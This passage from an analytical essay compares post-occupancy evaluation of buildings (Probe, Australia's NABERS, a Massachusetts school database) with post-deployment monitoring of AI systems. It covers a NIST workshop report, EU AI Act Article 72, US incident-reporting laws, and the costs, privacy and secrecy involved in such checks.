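Price doesn't explain why practices do so few studies. The National Research Council's *Overview* (2001) reported that US federal agencies paid as little as $1,800 for a standard questionnaire that took an hour to complete. An in-depth study with site visits and several days of interviews cost up to $90,000. Even $90,000 is less than 0.5% of the cost of a $20 million building.

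Vischer (2001), in *Post-Occupancy Evaluation*, argues that evaluations are hard to fund because commercial clients do not include them in the architect's fee, the builder's bid, the moving budget or the building's operating budget. Someone has to find the money separately for each building, after the people who might have asked for it have started another project. An evaluation may also need an engineer, an accountant and a survey researcher, and no single profession has all those skills.

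Many professionals also have reasons to avoid the results. Vischer observes that nobody wants outsiders to judge their work through a process they do not control. According to the National Research Council, some organisations fear having to make expensive changes if they ask occupants for their views. Federal executives worried that Congress would treat a reported problem as a weakness.

More specifically, architects fear that a study might give a client grounds to sue. One architect told Hay and colleagues that the practice would not evaluate buildings for "particularly litigious clients". Insurers have worried that POE increases claims, although another interviewee argued that it leads to better buildings and so should reduce risk in the long run. Both could be right, because the claim would concern the building under study, while the improvement would come in later buildings, which another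 company may insure. *Overview* and the interviews both report these fears, but neither measures how often a POE has led to a lawsuit. Hay and colleagues also interviewed only ten architects, all of whom already did evaluations, so the interviews provide little evidence about why most practices never start.

Even when results exist, they often fail to reach the people who could use them. In *Post-Occupancy Evaluations and Organizational Learning*, Zimring and Rosenheck (2001) examined 18 organisations that ran POE programmes or had once run them. Project managers, consultants and clients were mostly unaware of the POE findings. Staff who wrote design standards knew more about them, but Zimring and Rosenheck found no case of senior managers using them for strategic planning.

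New York City's school building authority tried to close this gap in 1997 by requiring the architect or engineer who designed a school to evaluate it. Designers then had to hear directly from the teachers and pupils who used their buildings. They also had an interest in a good result, so the authority reviewed each study before accepting it. It made some designers repeat interviews because it suspected they had introduced bias.

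Evaluation has lasted longest where one organisation builds repeatedly and benefits from the findings itself. Disney has evaluated its parks since the 1970s and uses the results to design and renovate them. For example, its engineers study how many visitors make a street feel pleasantly crowded, then use the answer to decide how wide to make the next one. A developer who sells an office on completion can't use the findings this way.

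### How Probe was funded and why it ended

The Probe surveys had no company like Disney to pay for them. The first eight cost a six-figure sum, far more than the magazine or the engineers' institution that published it could afford. Britain's fuel industries had once paid for such studies but largely stopped after privatisation. Academic funders would probably have found the work too multidisciplinary and not rigorous enough.

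In 1994 a government department opened part of its research budget to outside proposals and offered to pay up to half of a project's cost. Bordass and Leaman explain that the team covered most of the other half by counting the magazine's production costs and the time that owners, designers and occupants gave to the surveys, which the rules allowed. This did not quite cover everything, so team members did some of the work unpaid. Bordass and Leaman think the team was lucky to apply in the programme's first round, when there was little competition and reviewers had not yet settled on what they wanted.

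The findings benefited people who had contributed nothing. After one Probe report on leaky buildings, the president of the engineers' institution campaigned for airtightness. Bordass and Leaman believe that this almost certainly hastened the introduction of air pressure tests in the building regulations for England and Wales in 2002. If they are right, people in thousands of later buildings gained from the survey, and the team had no way to charge them.

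When the team proposed to continue the series in 2002–04, the funders replied that Probe should support itself commercially. That was difficult for research whose value came from being public. Suppose a survey costs £20,000 and saves each of 100 design firms £500 by helping them avoid a mistake. The total benefit is £50,000, but no firm will spend £20,000 to save £500, and each would rather wait for another to pay. The team could charge for access, but then firms that did not subscribe would keep making the mistake. Probe ended, and the government closed the funding programme in 2003.

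Probe weakened the argument about litigation by publishing faults in named buildings for seven years, although only with clients and designers who were willing to learn from them. The team also advised on some projects still under way, where it saw instructive conflicts between clients, designers and contractors that it felt unable to publish.

### Ratings based on a year of meter readings

Australia's NABERS (National Australian Built Environment Rating System) gives owners a commercial reason to pay for measurement. It awards offices and other buildings up to six stars for energy use, based on twelve months of metered use. An accredited assessor collects and verifies the data, as Li and colleagues describe, and the government manages the scheme. The calculation allows for floor area, climate and hours of use, so an office does not lose stars simply for opening 70 hours a week instead of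 50.

NABERS also rates the energy that owners control separately from the energy that tenants control. A "base building" rating covers shared services such as central cooling and lifts, while a tenancy rating covers the tenant's own lights and computers. A tenant that leaves computers on all night, like the one in the London office that Menezes and colleagues studied, would therefore lower its own rating and not the landlord's.

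Since 2010, Australian law has required owners to disclose an energy rating when they sell or let large office spaces. Hay and colleagues cite the rating scheme, NABERS, as a case where market and regulatory pressure forces owners to carry out at least part of a post-occupancy evaluation (POE). The owner pays for the assessor because a poor rating, or none, makes the space harder to let.

A commitment agreement extends this pressure to designers. The developer signs it at the design stage and promises a particular rating, which it can then advertise to tenants. The design team produces an energy model based on how people will use the building, and an independent reviewer examines the model. Once the building has been occupied for long enough, an assessor compares a year of meter readings with the promised rating. Compliance models are not checked this way. Engineers who know their forecast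 will be checked against meter readings have a reason to include details such as cleaners working in the evening.

Under the agreement, the developer and the tenants will be waiting for the rating, even though feedback takes just as long to arrive. After an ordinary project, there may be nobody who wants to know how the building performs.

The scheme works best on landlords who intend to keep their buildings, because a developer who sells early can leave the next owner with a disappointing rating. A building can also get a good energy rating despite faults whose effects on energy use cancel out, and the rating does not measure whether occupants are comfortable. NABERS has a separate rating for indoor conditions, but an owner who wants only the energy rating does not have to buy it.

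Rising ratings would not prove that commitment agreements save energy either, because the developers who sign them may be the ones who would have built efficient offices anyway. The studies of LEED had the same self-selection problem. To estimate the effect, a researcher would need meter readings from similar buildings whose developers did not sign. Mandatory disclosure makes those readings easier to find.

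Britain adopted the scheme for offices in 2020 as NABERS UK, with its own version of the commitment agreement, Design for Performance. British developers join voluntarily, without the disclosure rule that brings reluctant owners into the Australian scheme, so the British one will tend to attract confident developers.

A buyer of AI could write a similar agreement. Suppose a hospital pays 80% of the price of a note-taking tool at the start and the other 20% only if, after twelve months, doctors with the tool spend at least two minutes less per visit on records than doctors in comparable clinics without it. The vendor then has a reason to promise only what it expects to deliver. This agreement would raise two difficulties that an office landlord does not face. The vendor will probably replace the underlying model during the year, so the contract must specify whether the promise covers the new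 version. And the measurements would come from the hospital's own records system, whereas an office building's electricity meter belongs to neither the developer nor the tenant.

### Pooling findings in Massachusetts

Construction can use up an evaluation budget even after a government has approved it. Massachusetts once made POE a funded stage of the state's building projects. This worked for police stations, which all serve the same functions. The state built a prototype, evaluated it in use and corrected the design before repeating it. On other projects, according to Vischer, change orders (extra work agreed after construction has begun) often used up the evaluation money. The state also skipped evaluations of several new prisons because it was building them so fast that the results would have come too late to inform the next one.

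The Massachusetts School Building Authority, which helps pay for public schools in the state, now runs its own programme to check whether finished schools operate as intended and to draw lessons for those planning new ones (Romano, 2026, *Your buildings are talking. Are you listening?*). Each school district receives a report on its building. The authority also enters the findings in a central database, which it can use to produce summaries, public dashboards and warnings for current projects.

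Pooling matters because few people see enough schools to recognise a pattern. Suppose one new school in ten has a ventilation fault caused by a common design choice. An architect who has designed five schools has a 59% chance of never having seen the fault (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) and an 8% chance of having seen it more than once. A district may build only one school in a generation. An authority with evaluations of 60 schools would expect to find about six cases.

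According to Romano, the authority's manual says that the purpose is not to grade individual designers, contractors or districts. That should encourage people to speak openly, and it also suits problems that have several causes. In Romano's hypothetical case, people complain that a new building is dirty and blame the floors, but the real cause is that the organisation expanded the building without hiring more cleaners. To discover this, an evaluator needs frank answers from the managers, who may not give them if they expect a bad grade.

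The disadvantage is that a district choosing an architect may not learn which firms repeat the same mistake. NABERS can publish a grade for a named building because its assessors rely mainly on meters, which give the same reading whether or not the owner is candid. Romano works for a consultancy that advises on such assessments. The article describes how the Massachusetts programme operates but does not measure whether later schools are better.

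### What practitioners say about monitoring AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked practitioners what prevents them from monitoring AI systems after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report on three workshops held in April and May 2025. The first two had 33 experts from federal agencies and 26 from outside government, and the third had 157 participants. Two reviewers sorted statements from participants and excerpts from 87 papers by theme.

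They arrived at six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column applies each one to an invented case, an agent that pays a company's invoices.

| Category | Question it answers | Example for an accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of invoices it misread this month |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Hours when it was unavailable |
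| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | Whether clerks still open invoices before approving payment |
| Security | Can attackers exploit it? | Whether forged invoices get through |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether its records satisfy tax law |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people? | Whether small suppliers now wait longer for their money |

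Slow failures occur in several of these categories, and a company that watches only one can miss them. For example, a count of misread invoices would not show that clerks had stopped opening them. Rao and colleagues found a wider range of unsolved problems in human factors than in any other category, and the subject received a larger share of attention in the workshops than in the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that it may be relatively neglected.

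One obstacle is that the correct answer often arrives late. Calculating an error rate requires knowing what the system should have done, and this "ground truth" may take months to appear, cost too much to obtain or never exist. The company learns that its agent underpaid a supplier only when the supplier complains. Participants also said that some kinds of performance require long-term tracking, which means more logging and a longer wait for conclusions.

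The records may also be scattered. When an agent issues a refund, the model's supplier may hold one log, the company that runs the agent another, and the payment service a third. Unless all three use the same identifier for the transaction, an investigator may not be able to reconstruct what happened. Participants added that some employees use AI services through personal accounts, which their employers cannot see.

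Participants' comments on incentives closely resemble those from architects. They said that developers will not build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and that organisations have little reason to report incidents. Some organisations have information that would be useful to society but damaging to themselves. Researchers can also wait months for an organisation to approve a field study, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model.

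Large-scale harms are the hardest to record. Participants complained that current incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Rao and colleagues cite a paper on the question of how a database can record harm that is spread over thousands of people and that nobody can observe in any one person. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no central operator to monitor it and no way to recall a faulty version.

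Rao and colleagues' definition of monitoring makes this problem harder to solve. To keep the subject manageable, they limit it to the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, and leave out social and economic indicators. Yet the company in the example would have to look at the suppliers to establish that they wait longer. The work is also a record of opinions. The organisers took notes instead of making recordings, and they did not test any monitoring method or estimate how many organisations face each problem.

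Participants repeatedly asked who should do the monitoring, and Rao and colleagues leave the question open. A group mainly from Google proposes an answer for health care in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026). The developer would watch for changes in the model's performance, and the hospital would check whether staff can work with it safely. The group thinks complaints and serious incidents probably won't give enough warning, because people change what they ask as they get used to a model. They also concede that monitoring may be limited because separate organisations hold the data. If a patient receives poor advice at one clinic and falls ill a year later at another, neither the developer nor the first clinic may ever find out.

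### Legal duties and a harm without a date

Lawmakers can settle who has to monitor an AI system by making monitoring a legal duty. A hypothetical case can show how the new AI laws would deal with slow failure. A city uses an AI system to rank applications for housing benefit, and at first caseworkers read every file. Over 18 months they gradually stop reading the lowest-ranked ones, and the share of rejected applicants who were entitled to the benefit rises from 2% to 5%. Each wrongful rejection looks like an ordinary mistake, and nobody could name the day the system failed.

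Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering this case. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, including systems used to decide who qualifies for public benefits. Standard Intelligence, which sells compliance services, summarises the duty as actively and systematically collecting, documenting and analysing relevant data throughout the system's lifetime. The Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, covers any experience gained from using the system that might reveal a need for corrective or preventive action. Providers therefore have this duty even if nobody reports an incident, though a separate article covers serious incidents.

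How much the provider would discover depends on its monitoring plan. It might receive every ranking and every final decision from the city and still not know which rejections were wrong. Someone has to decide a sample of the rejected files again to find out. *Article 72* also deliberately excludes sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities from the duty. If police officers gradually stopped questioning a system's suggestions, the provider might have no right to the records that would reveal it.

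None of this will help the housing applicants soon. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act to give providers and deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 to meet their obligations, and those whose systems form part of a regulated product until 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). The monitoring duty should take practical effect on the same dates.

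The delay is partly due to unfinished work on the standards that would specify in detail how providers can comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

American state laws rely more on incident reporting. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. California's definition centres on events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. A slow rise in wrongful rejections would not meet that definition, so the developer would not have to report it. The city and the company that built its ranking system would probably fall outside both laws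 anyway.

Faster reporting would make little difference to slow harms even if the laws covered them. Suppose the city discovers the problem after 18 months, or about 548 days. A 15-day limit would get the report to the authorities by day 563, and a 72-hour limit by day 551. The stricter rule shortens the delay by 12 days, about 2%, because nearly all the delay comes before discovery, when neither limit applies.

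Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Because the audits will happen every year whether or not there has been an incident, an auditor could notice a gradual change that nobody has complained about. But the auditor will examine the model's developer, while the failure in this example arises in the city's offices.

| Law | What starts the duty | Who has to act | Would it reveal the wrongful rejections? |
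|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Supplying a high-risk system | The system's provider | Only if someone re-examines rejected applications |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The model's developer | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | The model's developer | No |
| Illinois audit law | The calendar, from 2028 | The model's developer and an auditor | Unlikely |

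These incident laws have a different purpose, and a 72-hour rule makes sense for a stolen or uncontrolled model. To catch slow harms too, a legislator could define an incident as a measured rate that crosses a limit. Suppose the city re-examines 400 randomly chosen rejected applications a month and must report if 15 or more were wrongly rejected. At the original error rate of 2%, it would find an average of 8 wrong rejections a month and raise a false alarm about once every five years. If the rate rose steadily from 2% to 5% over the 18 months, the first alarm would probably come within seven months.

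### Cost, privacy and secrecy

The city would have to pay for those checks. If each file takes 15 minutes and a caseworker costs €40 an hour, checking 400 files costs €4,000 a month, or €48,000 a year. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for the extra cost of complying with the rules for certain high-risk systems. A year of monthly checks alone would exceed that. The expense might be negligible for a large city, but a town that receives 200 applications a year would pay between €119 and €202 per application even at the Commission's figures.

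Some lawyers think the Act already overregulates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that its demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that this year's changes are largely cosmetic and only provide more time. Mills also points out that a later deadline does not make compliance cheaper.

Sampling can cost less and still be useful. If the city checked 400 files once a quarter, it would spend €16,000 a year and would probably still get an alarm by the ninth month. A small town could check all of its few rejected applications, though it would need longer to tell a trend from chance. The provider can write one monitoring plan for fifty cities and split the cost of writing it among them. But each city has to check its own files, since caseworkers may have stopped reading in some cities and not in others.

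These savings do more to reduce the cost of monitoring than to settle who should pay for it. If the provider pays, it will pass the cost on to its customers, and a competitor that monitors less will be cheaper. A legal duty on all providers to monitor removes that advantage. There is also a case for using public money to produce findings that help every city, such as a warning that caseworkers' attention tends to fade, for the same reason that Probe could not survive on subscriptions.

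Privacy is a stronger objection. Housing applications contain details of income, illness and family life, and participants in the NIST workshops worried that monitoring could intrude on users. Rao and colleagues also cite a paper noting that, without consent, companies may not legally be able to share activity logs that contain personal data, and that their promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

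The city could reduce the risk to applicants by checking the files itself and sending the provider only the totals, but this leaves out information that someone may need to find the cause of errors. If the number of errors rises from 8 to 20, for example, the provider cannot tell whether the additional 12 all involve foreign-language payslips. An inspector could find out by reading the original files at the city's offices, without taking copies. This costs more than sending a spreadsheet, and the inspector still sees private information, so the city should use it only after the totals have given cause for concern.

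Companies also object that failure rates are commercially sensitive. This objection is fair when comparing the rates would be misleading, as with crash rates when one company's cars drive in harder conditions than another's. Publishing the number and difficulty of each provider's cases along with its errors would make comparisons fairer, but it would also reveal more about the provider's customers to competitors.

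A database that pooled findings, as the one in Massachusetts does, but left out providers' names would let providers learn from each other's failures. However, city officials choosing a system could not tell which provider had the failures. Australian tenants, by contrast, can avoid an inefficient office because its rating is public. A regulator could combine the two approaches by publishing the results of random checks, which an outsider can repeat, and keeping interviews and detailed logs confidential. Staff are less likely to admit that they stopped reading the files if their names will appear in the report.
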